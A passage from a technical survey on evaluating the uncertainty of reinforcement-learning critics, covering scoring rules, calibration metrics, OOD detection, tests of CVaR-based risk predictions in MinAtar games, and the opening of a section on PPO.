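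*UfM* (2026), a paper on depth estimation with neural networks, points out that the NLL mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty. A critic with typical errors of 1 and σ = 1 has an NLL of 1.42. If better training halves its errors and σ stays at 1, the NLL drops to 1.04, although the critic has become underconfident by a factor of two. A calibrated σ of 0.5 would have given an NLL of 0.73.

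The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction. The score has the same units as the return, and its best possible value is 0. For a single-number prediction, it equals the absolute error. It is strictly proper and requires no density, so it works for every kind of distributional critic. For a quantile critic, it is approximately twice the average quantile loss.

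For the fair coin that pays ±1, the correct prediction has a CRPS of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for either payoff. The two-quantile critic, whose estimates the Huber loss pulled in to ±0.67, has a CRPS of 0.67, and a critic that predicts 0 with certainty has a CRPS of 1. In the mixture example, the average CRPS is 0.17 for the correct critic and 2.33 for the mixture critic.

CRPS changes little when a critic misses a rare, large loss. Suppose a return is −100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The correct distribution has an average CRPS of 0.99, and a critic that predicts 0 with certainty has 1.00. If the worst returns matter, the low quantiles should be tested separately. States with large return deviations also dominate the average. If one state in a hundred has a return deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, that state contributes about as much as all the others together, so returns need to be rescaled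 before comparing CRPS across tasks.

### When the scores disagree

Wibbeke and colleagues tested how far such metrics agree. They trained small ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic regression datasets, computed ten calibration metrics along with accuracy, sharpness and quantile loss, and ranked the datasets by each. NLL, CRPS, the interval score and the quantile loss gave similar rankings. The metrics based on bins or probability levels also agreed with one another, though ENCE did so only loosely. Some rankings were moderately reversed between the two groups. On one dataset, the model consistently scored as highly reliable under the proper scoring rules but received the worst rating under the binned metrics.

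They then applied four recalibration methods to the models for the 16 real datasets and counted changes in a metric of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one metric improved and another got worse, so a researcher who chose the metric afterward could present almost any recalibration as a success.

Part of this disagreement is unsurprising. A proper score includes accuracy, so an accurate model with poor error bars can rank high on NLL and low on quantile calibration, and both rankings are right about different things. The comparison needed cases with a known answer. For these, Wibbeke and colleagues drew each prediction from a normal distribution of known width around the true target, then spoiled the predictions in four ways:

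- They multiplied all standard deviations by 0.9.
- They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that varied from 0.9 to 1.1.
- They multiplied all means by 0.9.
- They varied the factors for the means from 0.9 to 1.1 and those for the deviations in the opposite direction.

ENCE, CWC and a variant of ENCE that uses squared errors got worse most consistently, as they should. In the fourth test, the other binned metrics wrongly improved on about half the datasets. Among the proper rules, only NLL reliably got worse when the means were wrong, and the proper rules generally did not react to the 10% cut in the deviations. CWC was the most stable over 100 repetitions of the fourth test. Wibbeke and colleagues still recommend ENCE as the practical choice, because CWC depends on the penalty η and checks only one confidence level, while ENCE has no penalty setting and can show errors in particular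 ranges of uncertainty. They advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases, with about 100 per bin.

These results are weaker evidence against the proper scoring rules than they appear, because the 3% threshold favors any metric whose ideal value is 0. A proper score is flat near its optimum, so small errors barely change it. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, shrinking σ by 10% raises the expected NLL by 0.8% and the CRPS by 0.3%, both below the threshold. With 1,000 cases in 10 bins, ENCE starts near 0, so the same change roughly doubles it.

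A further problem with the third test is that shrinking a prediction by 10% can make it more accurate if the prediction is the true target plus noise. For a target of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.81 × 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.21. A proper scoring rule that gave a better score after the shrinking may therefore have been correct, even though the shrinking was meant to make the predictions worse.

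The benchmark supports reporting more than one metric, which Wibbeke and colleagues also recommend. For a critic, a sensible set is coverage with width, ENCE with a fixed number of bins, and CRPS, all chosen before seeing the results. None of the benchmark's datasets had bootstrapped targets or a sequence of states, so its sample sizes apply to critics only if the test states are close to independent.

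### Scores for Z and scores for Q

The same formulas serve both kinds of uncertainty, but not equally well:

| Score | Proper | Testing Z with single returns | Testing an epistemic estimate of Q with reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and width | No | Suitable | The most direct test of an interval |
| Interval score | Yes | Suitable | Suitable |
| Quantile calibration error | No | Shows which part of the distribution is wrong | Needs a full distribution over Q, so many ensemble members |
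| ENCE | No | Checks only the variance | A natural match for ensemble disagreement |
| NLL | Yes | Only for critics with a density | Suitable with a normal approximation |
| CRPS | Yes | Suitable for every distributional critic | Suitable, directly from the members' predictions |

A common shortcut is to add the aleatoric and epistemic variances and score the total against single returns, but the score doesn't show which variance is wrong. In the 25-flip coin example, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.04. A critic that swapped the two would have the same total of 1.04 and the same score on every metric above, but its agent would keep exploring as if the coin had hardly been flipped. A critic that reported no epistemic variance would predict a total standard deviation of 1.00 instead of 1.02. Its ENCE would be 0.02, far below the noise of any realistic test.

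Errors in the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also cancel. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, a paper on calibrating ensembles of classifiers, note that ensembles with too much regularization usually overestimate aleatoric and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose returns have a variance of 1 everywhere, and the critic's squared value error is 0 in familiar states and 1 in unfamiliar ones. The critic's estimated aleatoric variance is 1.4 everywhere, and its estimated epistemic variance is 0 in familiar states and 0.2 in unfamiliar ones. Its total is then 1.4 in familiar states, where the correct value is 1, and 1.6 in unfamiliar states, where the correct value is 2. If the two groups are equally large, the average total is correct. Multiplying the total by a constant can't improve both groups, because it is too high in one and too low in the other.

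Rollouts let the evaluator score aleatoric and epistemic variance separately. With m rollouts from a state, the variance s² of the returns directly estimates the aleatoric variance. To estimate the epistemic variance, the evaluator squares the difference between the critic's Q and the mean return, subtracts s²/m to correct for noise in that mean, and averages the results over states with similar predicted epistemic variance. In the example, the estimated aleatoric variance is 1 and the reported value is 1.4, while in unfamiliar states the estimated epistemic variance is 1 and the reported value is 0.2.

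### Event probabilities

A critic that predicts Z can give the probability of an event that a user cares about, such as the policy reaching its goal. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution of the final score, the probability that the score lands between y⁻ and y⁺ is F(y⁺) − F(y⁻). Because of discounting, the value function does not give this probability, even when the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In the corridor, the always-down policy is certain to reach the rewarded exit from the top cell, but V there is 0.81.

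An event either happens or doesn't, so the expected calibration error (ECE) from classification applies. The evaluator groups the predictions into bins by probability and compares the average prediction p̄ₖ in each bin with the observed frequency ȳₖ:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{B}\frac{n_k}{N}\,|\bar y_k-\bar p_k|$$

Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, use it for a system that should alert its user when success becomes too unlikely. They tested it in two simulated tasks with fixed policies. One is a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft 2, in which the enemy receives random reinforcements. In the other, Tamarisk, the agent removes an invasive tree from a river network on a limited budget. The target was the range containing the middle 80% of final total rewards. For each task they used 2,500 episodes to train a quantile model at every time step, 2,500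 to correct it and 5,000 to test it, and repeated this with five random splits.

With 30 bins of equal width, the ECE was 0.013 for StarCraft 2 and 0.004 for Tamarisk. In a separate check, 80% intervals predicted at the start of an episode contained the final reward 80.3% and 79.9% of the time, respectively.

These results are good partly because some of the predictions are easy. Late in an episode the outcome is often nearly settled, and in most Tamarisk episodes the total reward stops changing within five steps. If nine predictions in ten are trivially right and the tenth is off by 10 percentage points, the ECE is only 0.01. The target range also contains 80% of rewards by construction, so a model that always predicted 80% would have an ECE close to 0 but could never raise a useful alarm. The results are weak evidence about deep critics, because the models were random forests and Guyer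 and Dietterich leave a comparison with the uncorrected model to future work.

Two strictly proper scores penalize the constant answer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, and the log loss is the NLL for a yes-or-no event. The constant 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, while a model that predicted every outcome correctly with certainty would score 0. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of robot policies, explains that the two scores treat confident mistakes differently. If the critic gives a 99% chance of success and the robot fails, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still below 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. The study also reduces the many confidences within one trial to a single value, which is appropriate because all the steps share one outcome.

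Using many small bins inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an ECE of about 0.10 with 300 episodes in 30 bins, and about 0.06 in 10 bins. But wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the predictions are 0.52 and the event happens 42% of the time, while the other half are 0.58 and it happens 68% of the time. In one bin from 0.5 to 0.6, both averages are 0.55 and the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.55 gives an ECE of 0.10.

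Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, compared estimators on 540 sets of classifier scores whose true ECE they measured from two million held-out samples. All estimators did badly on very small test sets. For the confidence in the predicted class, bins with equal numbers of samples did worse than bins of equal width, and a smooth estimator without bins did best at almost all sample sizes, though many estimators performed similarly above 300 samples. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, show that computing a binned ECE amounts to fitting a function to the test data, so cross-validation can choose the number of bins.

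*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues for dropping bins, since their choice matters even with unlimited data. The alternative is to sort the cases by predicted probability, keep a running sum of outcome minus prediction, divided by N, and take the sum's largest distance from 0 as the score. In the example above, the sum reaches −0.05 halfway through and returns to 0, so the score is 0.05 and the errors no longer cancel in it.

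Hoarau turns the epistemic calibration condition described earlier into a score for ensembles that predict event probabilities, called the expected epistemic calibration error. Hoarau computes it by binning cases on the members' joint predictions. If two members predict 0.4 and 0.8 and the event happens 90% of the time, their squared distances from 0.9 average 0.13, their variance is 0.04, and the bin's error is the difference, 0.09. Like the condition, the score depends on the mean prediction and gives no evidence about the size of the disagreement. On a set of image-classification tasks, random forests scored worst among the methods designed to produce a spread of predictions, and dropout scored better.

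### Joint predictions over several states

The scores so far evaluate predictions one state at a time, but an agent chooses by comparing states and actions. Suppose a critic estimates the values of two actions at 1.0 and 1.1, each with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the action estimated at 1.0 has a 36% chance of being better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain later state, that chance is 6%. Coverage, ENCE, NLL and CRPS are the same in both cases because the individual predictions are the same.

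Shared errors also affect averages. If the values of 100 starting states each have an error of 0.2, the error of their average is 0.02 when the errors are independent and 0.2 when all the states share the same error.

Scores for joint predictions, which the epinet studies also used, can detect shared errors. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) and *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) both make the case that good decisions can require accurate joint predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution of τ outcomes and the predicted one. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) estimates it as follows:

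1. Draw a random environment and training data from it.
2. Train the agent on the data.
3. Draw τ test inputs with their outcomes, and compute the probability p that the environment gives to all τ outcomes together and the probability p̂ that the agent gives.
4. Average log(p/p̂) over many test sets and environments.

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a bag of coins. Each coin has an unknown chance of heads, evenly spread between 0 and 1. An agent that gives every toss an independent 50% chance is right about any single toss. But the chance of two heads from the same coin is 1/3, and the agent predicts 1/4. The agent cannot learn which coins favor heads, so it is useless for choosing among them. With 1,000 coins and ten randomly chosen tosses, however, the same coin is tossed more than once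 in only about 4% of test sets, so the joint score hardly differs from a single-toss score.

Testing only one coin at a time has a different flaw: it misses errors about how the coins are related. An agent that wrongly believed all the coins shared one unknown chance of heads would get a perfect score. The proposed remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two random inputs and draws all τ test inputs from those two, so most test sets contain both repeated and different inputs. In a logistic regression problem with five or more input dimensions, 10,000 ordinary test inputs were not enough to produce a twofold difference in score between the ideal agent and one that always answered 50%, but ten were enough with dyadic sampling. On real datasets, tuned methods performed similarly on single predictions and differed significantly on joint ones.

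These experiments used supervised learning, in which the evaluator can cheaply generate new environments and retrain. For a critic, a workable version scores pairs of value errors. Let e be the vector of the critic's two errors against the reference values, and Σ the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the ensemble members' predictions for the same two cases. With a normal approximation, the joint NLL is

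$$\tfrac12\, e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \log 2\pi.$$

If the errors in a pair have correlation ρ but the critic treats them as independent, its expected score is worse by −½ log(1 − ρ²), even when each prediction is perfectly calibrated. The difference is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.16 for 0.95. By the logic of dyadic sampling, randomly chosen pairs of states will mostly be unrelated and reveal little about the correlation, so it is better to pair two actions in the same state or two states on the same path. Each training run gives only one draw of any error its states share, so the pairs have to come from several runs.

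## Testing the uncertainty by how it is used

Most papers on uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning report no calibration error. They test whether the uncertainty is useful: whether it rises in unfamiliar states, is largest where the critic's errors are largest, speeds up learning, or leads the agent to safer actions. These tests are close to what users want, and some need no rollouts. But an estimate of the wrong size can pass all of them.

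### Detecting unfamiliar states

In the usual test, the evaluator collects the critic's uncertainties in familiar states and in out-of-distribution (OOD) states and computes the AUROC. Suppose the uncertainties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in three familiar states and 0.3 and 0.5 in two unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar state has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Multiplying all five uncertainties by ten would not change the AUROC, so, like the correlations in the next test, it does not measure calibration. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that outlier detection in general often depends only on the ordering of the points.

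Charpentier and colleagues made OOD detection part of an early framework for evaluating uncertainty in reinforcement learning. They set out four properties, which they call desiderata:

1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment.
2. An agent that explores by epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that explores by aleatoric uncertainty.
3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments that are very different from the training environment.
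4. An agent that chooses actions by epistemic uncertainty should also cope better with changed environments.

They built four versions of DQN, one each with dropout, an ensemble, a Gaussian process on top of the network's features (deep kernel learning), and an evidential network called PostNet. PostNet estimates how dense the training data are near a state and converts that density into a number of observations. They trained each version with five random seeds on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

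The OOD test replaced the agent's observations with pure random noise. Deep kernel learning and PostNet achieved very high AUROCs, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. A second set of environments added noise of increasing strength to the observations, the actions or the transitions. Rewards fell as the noise on observations and actions grew, and deep kernel learning and PostNet raised their uncertainty for most kinds of noise. Noise on the actions was the hardest to detect. Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training; that of the other three methods rose or did not settle.

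These results favor methods that measure distance from the training data, but they give no information about the size of the uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1 before comparing the training curves. Pure noise is also easier to detect than a real fault, which usually leaves most of the observation intact.

Later benchmarks use more realistic faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on one DQN agent that lands the spacecraft, and introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through an episode. The best detector for each fault had an AUROC above 0.99 for noisy sensors, but only 0.70 when observations arrived a few steps late and 0.64 when the physics changed for only one action. A delayed observation is hard to detect because it looks normal on its own. Ensemble disagreement had an average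 AUROC of 0.72 over the nine faults.

The ensemble in this benchmark predicts the next state, not the value, and its disagreement does not depend on which state actually follows. If a stuck actuator fires the right engine when the agent commands the left, all members may still agree about where the left engine would take the spacecraft, so their disagreement stays low. Comparing the predictions with the actual next state can reveal the fault. The best detector in the benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.87, makes this comparison.

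The larger change since 2022 is in which scores the post-fault scores are compared with. Many uncertainty scores drift upward during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a score climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 steps, and a fault at step 167 has no effect on it. Every score after the fault is higher than every score before it, so comparing the two periods gives an AUROC of 1. Mittag and colleagues instead rerun the episode with the same seed but without the fault and compare scores at the same time step, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 in this example. With this correction, the AUROC of one detector on the landing task fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

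In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six environments. When scores were compared without matching the time steps, eight detectors appeared to detect a fault in runs that had none. They trained ten policies per environment and treated each policy, not each episode, as one observation. They chose the fault strengths without looking at any detector's scores. Ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the strongest published method and 0.96 for their own. The 0.86 is not an improvement on the earlier 0.72, because the main comparison included only the four faults that they could reproduce reliably in every environment, and late observations were not among them.

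A high AUROC shows that a score can detect changed inputs, not that it measures uncertainty about value. The test can even penalize a correct epistemic estimate. In the earlier chain from A to C, the agent had visited state A 10,000 times, but its value still had a standard deviation of 0.16 because of the rarely flipped coin in C. Suppose there is also a state D, which the agent has visited only 100 times and where the episode ends after a single reward with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of D's value is 0.10, so a correct critic is less certain about A than about D. The OOD test counts this as an error because D is less familiar, while a simple count of visits would rank the two states as the test expects.

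### Ranking states by value error

A more direct test is to check whether the uncertainty is larger where the critic's error is larger. The evaluator computes the critic's error in each state against a reference value and correlates it with the predicted standard deviation. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship, while the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

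In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a learned simulator for a walking robot. The simulator is a published ensemble of five models that predict the robot's next state, and their disagreement lowers the reward during policy training. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated normal distribution.

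To reach 68% coverage, the predicted deviations would have to be 6.6 times larger for one-step forecasts, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368. An agent whose penalty weight corrects the one-step shortfall would therefore still have a penalty almost five times too small over 100 steps. Part of the cause is that the simulator feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all members at every step, so their errors never diverge, much as shared targets make critics agree too much. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

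A high rank correlation may also be easy to achieve, because forecast errors grow with the number of steps and the step number alone ranks them fairly well. Singh checked that disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number from eight steps onward. For a critic, an evaluator could similarly check whether the uncertainty ranks the errors better than a count of similar states in the training data.

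Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, made such a comparison for robots that learn household tasks from demonstrations. They define "task-level calibration" as the correlation between a task's average uncertainty and the policy's failure rate on it. Disagreement between two policies gave a rank correlation of 0.75, and a new method that measures distance from the training demonstrations gave 0.77. Simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82.

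The demonstration count is the same for every starting situation within a task, so it cannot predict which of them will fail. The learned scores did only slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.61 for failures within a task. Keller and colleagues also handed the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy. They measured the gain on a scale where 0 is the gain from choosing situations at random and 1 is the gain from choosing them perfectly in hindsight. Across all tasks, disagreement scored 0.48 and the demonstration count 0.52, but the best result within tasks was 0.11. Part of the reason is that 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs of the same situation. That variation is aleatoric, so an epistemic estimate should not be expected to predict it.

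Even when a critic's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated, it correlates only imperfectly with the size of the critic's errors. Suppose the predicted standard deviations are 0.5, 1 and 2, equally often, and the errors are normally distributed with those standard deviations. The Pearson correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error is only about 0.53, because an error drawn from a wide distribution is often small. If the predicted standard deviations are instead 0.9 and 1.1, equally often, the correlation is about 0.13. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a critic is bad. Adding some very uncertain states to the test set can also raise the correlation without any change to the critic, so the correlations of two methods are comparable only when they are measured on the same states.

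The result can depend on which states and actions are tested. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), an ensemble's disagreement correlated with prediction error at 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and at 0.03 when the actions were random. An exploring agent needs good estimates most for actions its policy rarely takes, so an evaluator who tests only the policy's usual actions may overrate an estimate meant for exploration.

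Passing this test is enough for decisions that depend only on the order of the uncertainty estimates, but not for those that use a fixed threshold or a 90% interval.

### Faster learning

Charpentier and colleagues tested their second and fourth properties by having the agent draw one random value for each action, from either the epistemic or the aleatoric distribution, and take the action with the highest value. Every method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty learned faster and earned more reward in perturbed environments with epistemic draws than with aleatoric ones.

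This result is weaker evidence about the epistemic estimate than it seems. Suppose two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the critic's means are right. An agent sampling with an aleatoric standard deviation of 1 takes the worse action 44% of the time, and one sampling with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 takes it 8% of the time. An agent whose critic understated its epistemic uncertainty by a factor of five would almost never take the worse action, so it would do best at test time. The overconfidence would hurt the agent only during training, by cutting exploration short.

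Learning speed also depends on many things besides the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In Osband and colleagues' work on bootstrapped DQN, a vote among all ten heads often outperformed each individual head, even without exploration. So an ensemble can beat a single network because averaging improves its choices.

A change that improves an uncertainty estimate can also lower performance for another reason, which hides the improvement. When *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gave each ensemble member a random 75% of the data, as the statistical bootstrap requires, performance got worse. The members had less data to learn from, so the drop does not show that their disagreement was a worse estimate of uncertainty.

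Some tasks barely depend on the precision of the uncertainty estimate. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) has an agent practice on goals where the critics in an ensemble disagree. It reports that ensembles of three did about as well as larger ones on a maze task, and concludes that the method does not need very accurate epistemic uncertainty. With three critics, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half.

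*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic uncertainty to decide which stored transitions the agent trains on most often. The usual method, prioritizing by the size of the training error, favors transitions with random outcomes even when the critic's mean is already right. The paper's agent outperformed quantile-based agents on Atari games. This is good evidence that the estimate separates noise from missing knowledge well enough to choose useful transitions, but that mainly requires ranking transitions correctly, rather than getting the size of the uncertainty right.

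A less faithful estimate can be more useful, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues found with DEVOTE's sum of absolute values. Ablations like that one, which change only the uncertainty and keep the network, data and tuning fixed, are more informative than comparisons between complete agents. A simple control would be to shuffle the uncertainties among the states in each batch. If the agent still learned as fast, the uncertainty could not explain its success.

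### Safer choices and the excess Wasserstein gap

A risk-averse agent can choose the action with the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α fraction of returns. Counting accidents does not show whether the critic's risk predictions were right, since an agent that hardly moves may also have few accidents. Prasad therefore checked the predictions themselves, but only in states where they imply a trade-off between two actions.

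The measure is the one whose noise floor Prasad estimated by splitting rollouts, the excess Wasserstein gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means:

$$\Delta(s) = W_1\left(Z(s,a_1), Z(s,a_2)\right) - \left|\mu_1(s)-\mu_2(s)\right|$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which for a quantile critic is the average gap between matching quantiles, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the predicted means. Two small examples with two equally likely returns per action show what the subtraction does:

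| Returns of the first action | Returns of the second action | W₁ | Gap between means | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 1 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the second action is better at both quantiles, so a cautious agent and a bold one would both choose it. In the second row, the second action has a higher mean (1.5 against 1) but a worse lower quantile. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, against 1 for the first action, so an agent that maximizes the mean would choose the second action and one that maximizes CVaR would choose the first.

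Prasad proves that the excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Every sensible measure of risk then ranks the two actions in the same order. The excess does not measure errors that both actions share. If the true returns in the first row were always 1 and always 2, the critic would be badly wrong about the spread, but its excess of 0 would be correct.

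### Confirming and refuting a predicted trade-off

After correcting the earlier problems with copied random generators and fixed thresholds, Prasad computed the true excess in each tested state from the 2,000 rollouts per action. Separate tests then compared this excess with noise and with the critic's prediction.

A predicted trade-off counted as confirmed if the excess in the rollouts was clearly above the noise floor for that state. To test whether a prediction was refuted, Prasad resampled the rollouts with replacement many times and recomputed the excess each time. The prediction was refuted if it was larger than 97.5% of the recomputed excesses. Prasad tested hundreds of states, and therefore used a standard correction to keep the expected share of false findings at 10%.

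Even when tests confirm a trade-off, its size and direction may differ from the prediction. If the critic predicts an excess of 0.5 and the true excess is 0.1, the tests can confirm that the trade-off exists but reject its predicted size.

Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. QR-DQN had five random seeds per game, and C51 and IQN had three each. The games randomly repeated the previous action 10% of the time. Prasad tested 49 states per agent, 1,617 in total, drawn from the whole range of predicted excess. The "strongest" predictions are the top 2% of each agent's ranking.

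| Share of predictions refuted (strongest / all others) | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% / 20% | 84% / 15% | 66% / 5% |
| C51 | 81% / 10% | 95% / 16% | 57% / 5% |
| IQN | 64% / 7% | 79% / 7% | 40% / 8% |

None of the 1,617 trade-offs was confirmed after the correction. The average correlation between predicted and true excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of critic and game.

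The clearest errors came from Breakout states where the agent could no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 rollouts returned exactly the same value, but the critic predicted an excess as high as 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's strongest predictions in Breakout. Information missing from the agent's observation did not explain the errors either. Among states where the observation hid little, the tests still refuted 80% of the strongest predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix.

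The lower refutation rates for weaker predictions do not mean those predictions were better. Suppose the true excess in a state is zero and the noise floor puts the 97.5% limit at 0.08. A prediction of 0.4 is refuted, but a prediction of 0.05 cannot be, although it is also false.

As a baseline, Prasad shuffled each agent's predictions among its tested states and ran the refutation test again. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the predictions but removes their connection to the states. The test refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions and 79% of QR-DQN's real ones (165 of 210), so the critics matched their strongest predictions to states no better than chance.

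The truth-blind comparison and the near-zero correlations are both limited because these games seem to contain almost no real trade-offs of the size the critics predicted. If the true excess is close to zero everywhere, no placement is better than any other, and no prediction can correlate with it. The results are therefore strong evidence that the critics raise false alarms, but weak evidence about whether they would detect real risks.

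A control task partly fills this gap. At each of ten steps in a corridor, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a fair gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The observation shows g, and both options have the same mean, so the gamble adds only risk. For the last step, the true excess is exactly g. Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents and ran the same tests. The tests confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and the four exceptions were all states with g = 0, which involve no trade-off. The correlation between predicted and true excess was 0.92. When Prasad shrank the gambles to between 0.05 and 0.4, the tests still confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs.

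The control shows that the tests can detect real risk and that QR-DQN can learn it. But the control is an easy case, because the size of each gamble is visible and the episode is short. It does not show how well a critic separates real from spurious risk in a game that has both.

Several findings support the earlier explanation that training produces the spurious trade-offs. The trade-offs were already common after 500,000 steps, when the tests refuted 81% of QR-DQN's strongest predictions in Breakout. After 3 million steps the rate was 83%, although the score had nearly doubled. The trade-offs also differed between agents. When Prasad took a strong prediction from one agent and looked at the same state in the other four agents trained on that game, these typically reproduced about 4% of its size. Ranking states by predicted excess makes the problem worse because it picks out the largest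 errors. Averaging an ensemble, training for risk and recalibrating did not make the predictions reliable.

### Acting on the CVaR advice

Prasad also tested whether following the critic's CVaR would have led to safer choices. Of the states with the strongest predictions, the test used only those where the rollouts showed a clear difference in true CVaR between the two actions. For QR-DQN, this left 27 of 70 states in Breakout, 35 in Seaquest and 27 in Asterix.

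In Breakout, with α = 0.1, the action with the higher predicted CVaR was the safer one in 81% of states, compared with 44% for the action with the higher predicted mean. The average loss in true CVaR was 1.36 when choosing by the mean and 0.20 when choosing by CVaR. In Seaquest, choosing by CVaR was worse than chance, picking the safer action in 34% of states, compared with 63% when choosing by the mean. In Asterix the two rules were about equally good, at 52% and 48%.

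| Share of states with the safer action chosen (by CVaR / by mean) | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |

IQN's advice helped in Breakout (79% against 42%), was at chance in Seaquest and hurt in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no rule for predicting whether the advice would help.

These percentages rest on few states, and states from the same agent are not independent. The Seaquest result is below chance with p = 0.045 at α = 0.1 and p = 0.0008 at α = 0.25, but these p-values assume independence and so overstate the evidence. It is safer to conclude that the advice is unreliable than that it is systematically reversed in Seaquest.

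In Breakout, the CVaR rule probably helped more by correcting mistakes about the means than by avoiding risk. Suppose the action with the higher predicted mean has a CVaR that is lower by 1.36. It then loses 0.1 × 1.36 = 0.136 over the worst tenth of returns. For its true mean to still be higher, it would have to gain at least that much elsewhere, and the excess would be at least 2 × 0.136 = 0.27. Prasad's test can usually detect an excess above about 0.07, but it confirmed no trade-off in Breakout. So where the loss was this large, the action that the critic ranked first was probably worse on average as well.

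Prasad repeated the tests on two full Atari games, using one pretrained QR-DQN agent for each. In Breakout, the tests refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions. In Seaquest, they refuted only 2 of 14, because most of the predictions were too small to refute. They confirmed no trade-off in either game. Both agents had trained without the random action repeats that Prasad added for the test, so the spread they learned could not have come from chance in the environment. The result shows how large the spurious spread can be in a strong agent, but it is not an independent replication.

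The evidence therefore covers three small games in depth and two large ones thinly. The rollouts also followed policies that always take the action with the highest predicted value or, in one variant, the highest CVaR. Policies that explore, or that act in environments with larger real risks, could face trade-offs absent from these games.

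## Evaluating uncertainty in policy-gradient methods

A Q-learning agent chooses actions using its critic's value estimates, so errors in those estimates lead directly to bad actions. Policy-gradient methods optimize the policy directly and use the critic only to help with training. The best-known one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is used to train both simulated robots and language models. Little research covers uncertainty estimation with PPO. Only one of the 14 works listed in Lockwood and Si's review builds on it, and that work estimates only aleatoric uncertainty.

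### How PPO uses its critic

PPO trains two networks. The actor takes a state and outputs a probability for each action, and the critic predicts V(s), the expected return under the current actor. In each iteration the agent collects a batch of steps with the current actor, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted, and fits the critic to the new returns. It then discards the batch.

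The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. If θ stands for the actor's weights and J for the expected return, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

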